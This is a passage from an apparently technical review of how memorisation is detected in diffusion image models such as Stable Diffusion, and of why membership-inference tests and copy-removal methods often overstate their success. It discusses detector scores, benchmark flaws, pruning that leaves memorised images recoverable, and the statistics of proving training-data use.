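For a memorised prompt, these differences already have some of the structure of the final image, so they resemble one another. The memorisation score is the highest structural similarity (SSIM) between any two of ten such differences. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score had an AUC of 0.98 and a TPR of 87.6% at 1% FPR. When Hintersdorf and colleagues counted only prompts that reproduce a whole image, the TPR was 98.2%.

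They needed the score mainly to find the neurons involved in copying, and set its threshold one standard deviation above the average for ordinary prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, that threshold would flag about 16% of ordinary prompts, so a working detector would need a higher one.

Other signals come from cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt enters. For each position in the image, it gives the $n$ tokens of the prompt weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that add up to 1. The entropy of these weights is

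$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\log a_j$$

which is 0 when one token has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal. Ren and colleagues built a detector on this entropy in 2024. According to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, memorised prompts lead to more stable entropy.

Each attention layer consists of several heads, which calculate their weights separately. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared each head's weights with the prompt, $A^c$, and without it, $A^u$:

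$$S=1-\frac{\langle A^c,A^u\rangle}{\lVert A^c\rVert\,\lVert A^u\rVert}$$

Memorised prompts produced unusually high values in a few heads, mostly in the first four cross-attention layers. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in a layer made the output much less similar to the training image. Weakening the three lowest-scoring heads changed almost nothing, and weakening three at random had a moderate effect.

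### Sharpness and direction

A diffusion model implicitly assigns a probability density to every noisy image. If a prompt always leads to one picture, the density should have a narrow peak there. The sharpness of the peak is the curvature of the log-density, given by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$. For a Gaussian peak of width $\sigma$ over $N$ pixel values, the total curvature is

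$$-\operatorname{tr}H=\frac{N}{\sigma^2}$$

so halving the width makes it four times as sharp.

Computing a Hessian is slow, but the length of the noise prediction gives similar information. The score function $s$, which is the gradient of the log-density, equals the noise prediction times a negative constant that depends on the step. For the Gaussian peak, the average squared length of $s$ is also $N/\sigma^2$. In 2025, Jeon and colleagues used this connection to explain why Wen and colleagues' measure works, and refined the measure by including the Hessian.

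Sharpness alone is a poor detector. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, note that a prompt asking for a black background also creates a sharp peak, because the background pixels can hardly vary. Using only the curvature with the prompt, they detected 8.2% of memorised prompts at 1% FPR on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none on version 2.1. When they subtracted the curvature without the prompt, they detected 98.2% and 95.0% respectively. The subtraction in $d$ therefore matters as much as the size of the prompt's effect. Subtracting the curvature of an earlier, less-trained version of the model worked nearly as well on 1.4 and slightly better on 2.1.

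Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, added the direction of the prompt's effect. At low noise the density is anisotropic, meaning much sharper in some directions than in others, and they argue that length then says less. Writing $s^\Delta=s(x,c)-s(x)$ for the change that the prompt makes to the score function, their measure is

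$$M=\gamma_1\cos\!\big(s^\Delta_{t\approx0},\,s_{t\approx0}\big)+\gamma_2\,\lVert s^\Delta_{t\approx T}\rVert$$

The cosine is high when the prompt pushes the image in the direction it would have taken without the prompt. The other term is Wen and colleagues' measure at the first step, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance between the two terms. Both terms use the same pure noise, so the detector needs no generation steps.

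The theory behind the cosine measure concerns a nearly finished image close to the memorised picture. In practice, the network receives pure noise with a step number that indicates an almost clean image, a combination that does not occur in training. The theory doesn't explain why the measure should work on this input, so the case for using it rests on its test results.

### Broken images

Memorised prompts sometimes visibly damage the image. Huang and colleagues noticed this with PNDM, the default sampler of Stable Diffusion 1, which often gave memorised images oversharpened edges and broken textures. PNDM combines each noise prediction with the three before it, so the effect of one oversized step carries over into the next few. With DDIM, another common sampler, the final image looked normal, but some intermediate steps were still abnormally large.

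To detect this, Huang and colleagues measured the size $u_t$ of the change at each step and compared it with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for 50 ordinary prompts:

$$s_t=\left|\frac{u_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right|$$

The detector's score is the largest $s_t$ over the steps checked. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, this score is close to Wen and colleagues' measure, because the effect of a memorised prompt makes up most of each step.

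They also offer a proof that ordinary generations will, with high probability, stay within $\gamma$ standard deviations at every step. The chance of leaving that range is at most $2Te^{-\gamma^2/2}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With their settings of $T=50$ and $\gamma=3$, this bound is 1.11, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A threshold for this score therefore has to be set from data.

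### How the detectors compare

Two 2026 papers compared several of these signals on Stable Diffusion. Each cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Signal | Version 1.4, one starting noise (Asthana and Belagiannis) | Version 2.0, one starting noise (Asthana and Belagiannis) | Version 1.4, eight starting noises (Huang and colleagues) | Version 2.1, eight starting noises (Huang and colleagues) |
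|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.846, 11.6% | 0.848, 0% | 0.940, 69.8% | 0.948, 63.9% |
| Size of the prompt's effect | 0.976, 89.6% | 0.948, 73.9% | 0.998, 98.8% | 0.993, 98.6% |
| Sharpness | 0.987, 90.8% | 0.959, 74.0% | 0.999, 99.4% | 0.991, 86.3% |
| Anisotropy | 0.994, 93.5% | 0.953, 79.1% | – | – |
| Size of each step | – | – | 0.9995, 99.2% | 0.996, 97.3% |

Huang and colleagues used all 50 steps, except for sharpness, where they used three because of the computation required. Asthana and Belagiannis compared versions that need no generation steps, which probably explains why attention did so much worse in their tests.

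Attention is clearly the weakest signal, but the order of the others is uncertain. On version 1.4, the anisotropy measure caught only about 13 more of the 500 memorised prompts than sharpness did, and the threshold depended on the five highest-scoring of 500 ordinary prompts. On version 2.1, Wen and colleagues' 2024 measure had a higher TPR than the step-size score in every setting Huang and colleagues tried.

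Using more starting noises improved detection more than changing the signal did. On version 2.0, the TPR of the 2024 measure rose from 73.9% with one starting noise to 87.6% with four. The best other measure reached 79.1% with one starting noise. Asthana and Belagiannis also found the 2024 measure faster on version 1.4, where scoring ten prompts took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for their own measure and 5.4 seconds for sharpness.

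### Finding the copied region

When a model copies a product photograph but changes the colour of the product, a single score for the whole picture can't show which part is the copy. Kim and Lee calculate the difference in curvature separately for each position $i$ in the image:

$$\Delta h_i=-H_{ii}(x_t,c)+H_{ii}(x_t)$$

A high value means that part of the picture is much more tightly constrained with the prompt than without it. The squared difference between the two score functions at each position can be used instead and takes less compute.

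Kim and Lee tested the maps against Webster's masks, which mark the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training images. They measured the overlap between map and mask as a share of the area covered by either. On partial copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, their maps scored 0.90 and Bright Ending, an earlier method based on attention, scored 0.75. Marking the entire picture as copied would have scored 0.56. On version 2.1, the two methods scored almost the same on partial copies, and Bright Ending did better once the test included images that were not copies (0.96 against 0.87). Kim and Lee gave each method the threshold that worked best on the test images, so the overlap would probably be lower on new ones.

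The curvature map shows where pixels have stopped varying. Kim and Lee say it does not work well for memorised concepts, such as a celebrity's face or an artist's style, because these can vary across the whole picture.

### Early warnings with a limit on false alarms

A detector that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, limit the chance of any false alarm during a generation. They use conformal calibration, which sets a threshold by ranking the scores of examples known to be negative. Their model generates CIFAR-10 images without prompts, and its training set included extra copies of 100 images, 50 of each. The procedure is:

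1. Generate 25,000 images in 18 steps each, recording a signal at every step. One signal is a form of sharpness, and the other measures how uneven the activations inside the network are.
2. Label each finished image by its SSCD similarity to the nearest training image. Above 0.9 counts as memorised and below 0.5 as generalised. Discard everything in between.
3. Use some of the labelled generations to train a small network that estimates, from the signal so far, the probability $q_t$ that the current generation will end in a copy.
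4. Take $n$ generalised images that played no part in this training, and record the highest $q_t$ that each one reached on the way.
5. Sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

6. During a new generation, raise an alarm as soon as $q_t$ exceeds the threshold.

Jing and colleagues used 383 calibration images. With a limit of 5%, $k$ is 365, so the threshold is the 19th-highest value. A new generalised image is equally likely to take any of the 384 places in the combined ranking, and 19 of those places are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 19/384, or 4.9%. This limit covers all 18 checks together, because the ranking uses the highest value from each generation.

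They also tried giving each step its own threshold and a share of the 5% false-alarm allowance. This needs at least 359 calibration images instead of 19, and it was more cautious than necessary, flagging only about 2% of generalised images. The single threshold had a false-alarm rate of nearly 5% and usually gave earlier warnings. With the activation signal, it caught 99.6% of memorised images at an average noise level of 7.7, compared with 4.9 for separate thresholds. The noise level starts at 80 and falls to 5.3 by the eighth step.

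The limit on false alarms holds without any assumption about the distribution of the scores, but new images must come from the same model with the same sampling settings. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. An evaluator with the minimum of 19 calibration images has a 13.5% chance of getting a false-alarm rate above 10%. With 383 images, the rate will usually be between 3% and 7%. The method does not guarantee how many copies it will catch.

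The discarded images are a bigger problem. Of the 25,000, Jing and colleagues labelled 2,881 as memorised and 5,104 as generalised, and discarded 17,015. The guarantee therefore applies to about a fifth of what the model produces. In use, the detector would also run on images like the discarded 68%, and its alarm rate on them is unknown. Leaving them out also makes detection look easier, because only the clearest cases remain.

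Creating the labels requires searching the training set, so the method still needs this search, but during preparation rather than at run time. The labels also depend on SSCD, which Ma and colleagues found was often inaccurate on CIFAR-10's small images.

### What the detectors were tested on

Most of the scores for Stable Diffusion come from tests on the same two lists of memorised prompts, 500 for version 1 and 219 for version 2. Most of these prompts come from Webster's extraction work. The tests show that the detectors recognise copies already found, but provide much less evidence about whether they recognise copies that earlier searches missed.

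The way Webster found the prompts may favour these detectors. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe one of Webster's signals as how much the model modifies the noise in a single step. Several of the detectors also rely on the first step, so Webster's lists probably contain too many prompts that these detectors catch easily. Prompts that lead to a copy more gradually could be missing from the lists and also escape the detectors.

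Kim and Lee found that about 85% of the 219 prompts for version 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", a flooring brand. A detector that recognised only these prompts could reach a TPR of about 85%.

Wen and colleagues assumed that their 2,000 comparison prompts were not memorised. These prompts came from research captions, a gallery of users' prompts, Stable Diffusion's own training data and random strings of characters. Later tests mostly used research captions, users' prompts and text written by GPT-4, which don't read much like captions from online shops, so a detector might benefit from the difference in style. This is somewhat less of a concern for Huang and colleagues' score, because the normal range of step sizes was similar for ordinary prompts from several sources.

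Memorised prompts do not always produce a detectable copy. Huang and colleagues generated one image from each of the 500 memorised prompts, and only 57.4% of the images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to the training image. Some of the others were probably partial copies, which SSCD tends to score low, and some prompts may produce copies only from certain starting noises.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, checked 61 images from MemBench, a newer benchmark of memorised images and the prompts that trigger them. They generated pictures for each image and for $N$ control images that the model had not memorised, then measured how closely the pictures resembled the image they belonged to. If $s_i$ is the result for the image in question and $s_{c_j}$ the result for control $j$, the probability of so high a value by chance is

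$$p_i=\frac{1+\#\{j: s_{c_j}\ge s_i\}}{N+1}$$

Of the 61 images, 36 passed a threshold that allows 5% false discoveries on average. When Majhi and Bagchi used the closest copy of each image instead of the typical one, 46 passed. The remaining images may still be memorised, but the evidence that they are is weaker than their inclusion in a benchmark suggests.

The choice of comparison images was crucial. When Majhi and Bagchi ranked each image among random images instead, 596 of 2,365 controls wrongly appeared to be memorised. This is because a picture generated from a caption about a red car, for example, looks more like the captioned image than like a random photograph.

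Kowalczuk and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorised prompts, because developers of newer models curate their training data more carefully and remove duplicates.

### When copies are rare

The tests use roughly equal numbers of memorised and ordinary prompts, or a few times more ordinary ones. In real use, memorised prompts are likely to be far rarer. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is memorised, and that a detector catches 95% of these with a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million prompts:

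| | Prompts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94%. A copying rate of one in 10,000 is not especially pessimistic. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found about one copied image per 3,200 captions when they prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of its most duplicated training images, and everyday prompts should cause copying less often.

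The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be right. A test with 500 ordinary prompts is too small to establish this, because even if the detector raised no false alarms, the evaluator would need more than 30,000 ordinary prompts to be 95% confident of a rate that low.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software slightly alters the prompt and generates again, disturbing 1% of users may be acceptable. If somebody reports each alarm as a copyright violation, more than 99% of the reports will be wrong. An auditor can use the detector to narrow a million prompts down to about 10,000, then search the training set for copies of the images generated from them.

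### Images that outlast their prompts

Developers often use these signals to prevent copying as well as to detect it, for example by adjusting the prompt until $d$ falls. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) acknowledges that such methods mask memorised information that may remain in the weights. Majhi and Bagchi applied their test to three of these methods, using images they had confirmed as memorised. Two thirds of the images were no longer detectable after random changes to the prompt, five sixths after rescaling the attention weights, and all of them after optimising the prompt's embedding. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the results apply only while the method is switched on, and anyone who has downloaded the model can switch it off.

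Pruning is meant to be more permanent. NeMo, Hintersdorf and colleagues' method, switches off neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorised prompt, and Wanda removes individual weights on a similar principle. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether pruning had removed the images from the model. They started from the known prompt and ran their 50-step embedding search, which rarely reproduces an image that the model has not memorised. The table shows the share of images that the pruned models copied in at least one of ten attempts.

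| Model and pruning method | Known prompt | Optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

A model that stops copying an image from a known prompt may still contain that image. NeMo switches off neurons until the agreement between first steps falls below a detector's threshold. For most prompts, that detector would no longer flag the pruned model, yet nearly all the images were still recoverable.

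The optimised embedding didn't have to resemble the original prompt. Kowalczuk and colleagues started 100 searches for one image from random embeddings. All 100 succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were widely scattered. Different embeddings for the same image also led the pruning methods to select different weights. The image is therefore more likely to be stored across much of the network than in a few neurons or attention heads. When switching off a few of these stops the copying, it is probably because they connect a particular prompt to the image.

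When Kowalczuk and colleagues increased Wanda's pruning from 1% to 10% of the weights in the layers it targets, the memorised images disappeared, but the model's output became much worse. Training the whole model further worked better. At each stage they searched for embeddings that brought a memorised image back, then trained the model to produce similar but different pictures from them. After five passes through the data, the search recovered 2% of the memorised images on version 1.4 and 6% on version 2.0, and image quality on version 1.4 did not decline.

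That is the best result so far, but Kowalczuk and colleagues tested the model with the same kind of search they had trained it to resist. A search that also adjusted the starting noise, as InvMM does, might still recover some of the images. All of these searches require the model's weights, so a user who can only type prompts into a website would find the images much harder to recover.

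## Membership inference and its need for comparison images

A photographer may want to know whether a company trained a model on her pictures, even if the model never reproduces them. Membership inference is a way to test this. The evaluator calculates a score from the model's predictions for an image and calls the image a member of the training set if the score is below a threshold.

The simplest score is the denoising loss, but it varies with the random noise and is low for any plain image.

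### What the tests compute

Three widely used tests, SecMI, PIA and PFAMI, refine the loss. SecMI uses the network's own predictions instead of random noise. One prediction moves a slightly noisy version of the image a step further into noise, and another moves it a step back. The score is the distance between the start and end points, which should be shorter for a member.

In PIA, the evaluator gives the network the clean image and records the noise it predicts, $\hat\varepsilon_0=\varepsilon_\theta(x_0,0)$. The evaluator then adds this noise to the image and measures how far the network's next prediction is from it:

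$$R_{\text{PIA}}(x_0)=\left\lVert \hat\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon_0,\;t\right)\right\rVert$$

PFAMI corrects for images that are easy to denoise. The evaluator compares the loss on an image with the loss on ten crops of it. A photo of plain sky has a low loss whether or not it is cropped, while a training image should have a clearly lower loss than its crops.

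GSA uses a classifier instead of a single score. For each image, the evaluator calculates gradients, which describe how a training step on that image would change the network's weights. The evaluator then feeds the sizes of these gradients in different parts of the network to a classifier they have trained on known members and non-members. GSA requires the model's weights. The loss-based tests need only the network's noise predictions for inputs the evaluator chooses, but commercial image generators rarely provide even those.

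### Where the threshold comes from

To set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the evaluator scores a set of known non-members and picks the value that 1% of them fall below. With 2,500 non-members, 25 images determine the threshold at that rate, and only two or three determine it at a rate of 0.1%.

The non-members have to come from the same source as the members. If the members are tidy product photographs and the non-members are crowded street scenes, the members will have a lower loss because they are simpler, and the test will appear to work even on a model that trained on neither group. Membership inference therefore needs a held-out set, which an outsider investigating a released model usually lacks.

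Liang and You found that earlier evaluations used non-members from a different source than the members, models over-trained by hundreds or thousands of passes through a small training set, or both. One common test model had made 4,096 passes through 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Liang and You say that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made only one pass through its 600 million images.

### Testing on pre-trained models

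Liang and You's benchmark, CopyMark, has five setups. Two repeat earlier evaluations, including their faults, and three use models trained for a single pass over their data. The last column gives Liang and You's assessment.

| Model | Members | Non-members | Passes | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | CelebA-HQ faces | FFHQ faces | 500 | Over-training, shifted non-members |
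| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | COCO | 1 | Shifted non-members |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | LAION | 1 | None |
| CommonCanvas-XL-C | CommonCatalog (openly licensed images) | COCO | 1 | Minor shift |
| Kohaku-XL-Epsilon | HakuBooru (comic art) | HakuBooru | 1 | None |

For each setup, Liang and You drew 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members at random and used them to set the thresholds or train the classifiers. They then drew another 2,500 of each and ran the resulting tests on these new images. Earlier evaluations had usually reported results on the same images used to set the threshold.

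The table gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR of the loss-based tests, measured on the images that set the thresholds.

| Setup | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ and FFHQ | 0.613, 7.3% | 0.625, 2.3% | 0.917, 49.9% |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION and COCO | 0.699, 28.9% | 0.762, 31.2% | 0.587, 21.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION only | 0.523, 1.3% | 0.535, 1.3% | 0.510, 1.6% |
| CommonCanvas | 0.500, 0.9% | 0.518, 1.2% | 0.503, 1.2% |
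| Kohaku | 0.501, 1.2% | 0.505, 0.8% | 0.498, 1.0% |

Replacing the COCO non-members with LAION ones reduced PIA's AUC on Stable Diffusion from 0.762 to 0.535, and its TPR at 1% FPR from 31.2% to 1.3%. The model and the source of the members stayed the same, so nearly all of PIA's apparent success came from the difference between LAION and COCO images.

An AUC of 0.535 is a little higher than chance would normally produce with 5,000 images, so a weak membership signal may remain. It is far too weak to identify individual members. At the 1% threshold, PIA flagged 1.2% of the fresh members and 0.9% of the fresh non-members.

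Liang and You attribute the failure to the single pass through the data. Training on an image once barely lowers its loss, and the random noise used to calculate the loss can easily hide the difference. They did not test heavily duplicated images separately. A model trains on those many times even in a single pass, so the tests might work better on them.

### A classifier with no access to the model

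GSA appeared to do much better, but its classifier had trained on the first set of images, so its perfect scores there were not evidence that it could detect members. To interpret its results on fresh images, Liang and You added a blind baseline. They trained ConvNeXt, an ordinary image classifier, to tell members from non-members using only the images themselves. If both groups come from the same distribution, a blind classifier can do no better than chance.

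Balanced accuracy is one fair way to compare them. It averages the share of members and the share of non-members that a test classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. These figures follow from the published error rates on fresh images. The two versions of GSA differ in how many gradients they calculate per image, and the blind baseline uses its 1% threshold.

| Setup | GSA, one gradient | GSA, 20 gradients | Blind baseline |
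|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ and FFHQ | 97.0% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION and COCO | 88.1% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION only | 57.1% or 71.6% | 58.6% or 69.7% | 53.3% |
| CommonCanvas | 78.9% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| Kohaku | 57.4% | 56.2% | 55.7% |

In both setups copied from earlier work, the blind baseline did better than every membership test. Liang and You described the shift in CommonCanvas as minor, based on a simple check in which they reduced each picture to three numbers and looked for a plane that separated the groups. The CommonCanvas result contradicts that description, since ConvNeXt separated the groups 86% of the time.

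Even HakuBooru seems to have a slight shift, since chance alone would typically move the blind baseline less than one percentage point from 50%. Liang and You took the members from the range of ID numbers that the model's developer had used for training, and the non-members from outside it. If the numbers follow upload date, the two groups would differ in age and perhaps in style. GSA's results on HakuBooru were so close to the blind baseline's that they are not evidence of membership.

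Some signal may remain in the LAION setup, but its figures are unreliable. GSA outputs only yes or no, so its error rates should be the same at both thresholds, as they are in the other four setups. For LAION, the published error rates differ between the thresholds, and the blind baseline's reported AUC is impossible given its TPR. GSA beat the blind baseline on either set of figures, by between 4 and 18 percentage points.

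That advantage could come from training, or from differences in style that the gradients of a very large network reflect but a classifier trained on 5,000 pictures missed. Running GSA with the same LAION images on CommonCanvas, which was trained on a different collection, would help to settle this, because any success there could hardly come from membership. Either way, GSA wrongly flagged at least 27% of the LAION non-members, which is too many to support an accusation against anyone.

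### Newer tests on heavily trained models

Several tests published in 2026 report much higher detection rates. Most of their evaluations use non-members from the same source as the members, which avoids one of the two faults CopyMark identified, but none of them avoids the other, over-training.

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, start from the formula for the minimum of the loss, in which the best prediction is a weighted average of the training images. Let $Y$ be a training image drawn at random with those weights when the input is the candidate image $x$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the average squared distance from $Y$ to $x$ has two parts:

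$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-x\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbb{E}[Y]-x\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(Y)$$

For an isolated training image at low noise, both parts are close to zero. Do and Alabi say that earlier tests measure only the distance from $x$ to the average. Suppose the training set consists of the points −1 and 1, and the candidate $x$ is 0. The average is also 0, so the candidate looks like a member if only the distance is measured. The spread around the average is 1, which shows that the candidate isn't a member.

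The evaluator cannot calculate either part without the training set, but can estimate both from the network's predictions:

1. Scale the clean image as the noising process would at step $t$, and record the network's noise prediction.
2. Add a small random perturbation to every pixel and record the prediction again. Repeat as often as the query budget allows.
3. Estimate the distance from the average length of the perturbed predictions, and the spread from how much the predictions change in the direction of each perturbation.
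4. Add the two estimates with weights chosen on images already known to be members or non-members.

With 31 predictions per image, DIME had an AUC of 0.939 and a TPR of 50.8% at 1% FPR on CIFAR-10. The best earlier test in the comparison had a TPR of 17.0%. Do and Alabi used held-out CIFAR-10 images as non-members, but their model came from the work that introduced SecMI, so it has the over-training that Liang and You criticised. On ImageNet, DIME's TPR was 15.3%. The non-members there came from ImageNetV2, which was collected separately, so that test may suffer both from over-training and from non-members that differ from the training images.

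Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, correct for plain images in a different way. Their temporal self-calibration compares an image's loss at one noise level with its losses at a lower and a higher level. Writing $\ell$ for the logarithm of the loss and $\lambda$ for the signal-to-noise ratio on a logarithmic scale, the score is

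$$r(x)=\ell(x,\lambda)-\tfrac12\big(\ell(x,\lambda-\Delta)+\ell(x,\lambda+\Delta)\big)$$

If an image is three times as hard to denoise at every level, its three losses triple and its score stays the same. Suppose a simple unseen picture has losses of 4, 2 and 1 from the noisiest level to the cleanest, which gives a score of 0. A complicated training image might have losses of 12, 4.5 and 3. Its middle loss is more than twice the simple picture's, but lower than expected from the other two losses, so its score is −0.29 and it looks like a member.

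Joseph and Hoshen trained models on half of each dataset and used the other half as non-members, so there was no distribution shift between members and non-members. They also tested the same training runs at two stages, which shows how much the results depend on over-training. Each cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Dataset | About 2,000 passes | About 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.853, 20.6% | 0.959, 62.3% |
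| CIFAR-100 | 0.850, 18.2% | 0.959, 57.1% |
| STL-10 | 0.637, 3.3% | 0.778, 9.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.621, 2.8% | 0.786, 12.3% |

Halving the training to 2,000 passes cut the detection rate by about two thirds or more. On Tiny ImageNet, this left the rate at less than three times what guessing would give. Since 2,000 passes is still far more than one, these results give little reason to expect the test to work on Stable Diffusion's original training data.

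Results from different papers are not comparable, even when the datasets have the same name. On STL-10, PIA's TPR at 1% FPR was 4.1% in Joseph and Hoshen's tests and 70.5% in Do and Alabi's, where DIME reached 98.0%. Do and Alabi trained their STL-10 model on 10,000 images instead of 50,000, but for only 18,000 steps. That would be about 230 passes over the data if they also used Joseph and Hoshen's 128 images per step, which seems too short a run to expose nearly every member. A blind baseline would show whether the member and non-member images themselves differ.

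Do and Alabi provide a useful check of this kind by testing models trained with and without differential privacy, which adds noise to the weight updates to limit the influence of any one image. They trained the models on 1,000 CelebA faces, and no person appeared in both the training and comparison images. Five membership tests had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.87 without differential privacy, and between 0.48 and 0.53 with it. If the faces in the two groups had differed in some obvious way, the tests would probably still have separated them.

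### Small private training sets

Over-training is less of a fault when the model really trained many times on a few pictures. People often fine-tune a public model such as Stable Diffusion on a few hundred or a few thousand images of their own.

For a model fine-tuned from a public one, Joseph and Hoshen propose subtracting the public model's log-loss on an image from the fine-tuned model's. The two losses had a correlation of 0.989 on COCO, so the subtraction removes most of the variation between images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 COCO images for about 80 passes. With 20 predictions per image and no captions, their method had an AUC of 0.999 and a TPR of 98.5% at 1% FPR. Temporal self-calibration, which uses only the fine-tuned model, had a TPR of 29.2% on COCO after a training run three times as long.

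Subtracting the public model's loss also makes the choice of non-members less critical, since each image serves as its own comparison, but non-members are still needed. Fine-tuning on one artist's drawings would probably lower the loss on her other drawings too, so estimating the drop to expect without membership requires unused drawings in the same style.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, designed a test for people who can generate images but cannot inspect the network's predictions. It exploits the fact that the last step of Stable Diffusion's noising process leaves about 7% of the image's amplitude in the noise. A network can therefore learn to connect faint traces in the starting noise with particular training images. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

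1. Run the sampler backwards on the public model, which turns the candidate image into a starting noise that contains traces of it.
2. Generate an image from that noise with the fine-tuned model, using the candidate's caption.
3. Measure the pixel distance between the result and the candidate. A short distance suggests membership.

Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 416 to 2,500 images and took non-members from the same collections. On COCO, their attack had an AUC of 0.905 and a TPR of 21.8% at 1% FPR, compared with 0.622 and 7.0% when it used ordinary random noise. When they replaced the true captions with ones written by another model, the attack's AUC fell to 0.635 and its TPR to 5.6%. An outsider would rarely know the true captions, so these lower figures are more realistic. The attack also needs a website or programming interface that lets users set the starting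 noise.

### Why a false positive rate is hard to prove

Even a test that performs well in the laboratory may not convince a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an accuser must show that the test would be unlikely to flag the image if the developer had not trained on it. For a training set $D$ and an image $x$, that probability is

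$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\big[R_f(x)<\tau\big]$$

where $f$ is a model trained without the image and $R_f(x)$ is its score. The probability is over repeated training runs, with the image held constant. Estimating it directly would mean training the model again without the image, perhaps many times. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training set and couldn't afford the training.

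Accusers instead measure how often the test flags other images that the developer did not use, which is a different quantity. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all training runs that exclude $x$ produce a model with a loss of 0 on $x$, and the other half produce a model with a loss of 1. Every other unseen image always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag $x$ in half of those runs, but its false positive rate measured on the other images would be zero.

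They also consider three ways of finding better comparison data, mostly with examples from language models. Data published after the model's training cut-off differs from the training data in subject and style. Restricting the comparison to material from just before and just after the cut-off reduces that difference, but the test then covers only recent material, which the developer may not have collected. Unpublished drafts of the same work avoid the problem of dates, but publishing a work changes what else appears on the web. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an alternative the author had rejected. A well-known photograph has the same problem, because other people's pictures imitate it.

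Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence:

- **Random canaries.** Before publishing, the owner draws a meaningless code at random from $N$ possibilities and hides it in the work. If the real code is among the $k$ that the model favours most, the chance of a false accusation is at most $k/N$. SolidMark's random borders rest on the same principle.
- **Watermarks.** The owner adds a hidden random pattern to the work, then looks for traces of it in the model's output. A statistical test gives the probability that they would appear by chance.
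- **Extraction.** The owner gets the model to reproduce the work closely. The chance of a false accusation is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of outputs that would have been equally plausible.

Canaries and watermarks do not help with images already in circulation. Extraction does, but only for the few images that a model reproduces. The formula for extraction also shows why a copy from a short ordinary prompt is better evidence than one an optimiser produced by adjusting thousands of numbers. Liang and You also favour extraction, because they understand copyright law to require generated images that are substantially similar to the owner's work.

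Zhang and colleagues' argument is strongest when the accuser picked the image. If somebody instead chooses the image at random from a pool, and the developer could have used only that one, the other images in the pool give a valid false positive rate, provided that publishing the chosen image did not affect the rest of the training data. This follows from Zhang and colleagues' own mathematics, and canaries work this way.

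Fine-tuned models also provide a partial answer, because fine-tuning takes little enough compute that anyone with the public model can repeat it many times without the disputed image. But an outsider still has to guess what else was in the training set. Joseph and Hoshen describe their scores as statistical evidence about candidate images, and warn that a negative result does not prove an image was left out.

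Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference when the evaluator controls the training, as in research on privacy defences. They also consider it a sound way to narrow down a large batch of generated images before checking them for copies by other means, because a miss or a false alarm then does little harm.

### Pooling many images from one owner

A photographer with thousands of pictures in a training set does not need to identify any particular one to show that her work was used. If a test flags her pictures slightly more often than it would had they not been in the training set, the excess across the whole collection may be convincing evidence.

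Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Membership is Ownership* to detect stolen models. The owner of a model keeps a secret list of some of its training images, 5,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. When a suspicious model appears, the evaluator does the following:

1. Add noise to each secret image at 50 random steps, recover the clean image in a single prediction each time, and take the 25th percentile of the errors as the score.
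2. Use a separate set of networks, trained on non-members from the same domain, to predict what range of scores the image would have if it were not a member.
3. Flag the image if its score is in the lowest 0.1% of that range.
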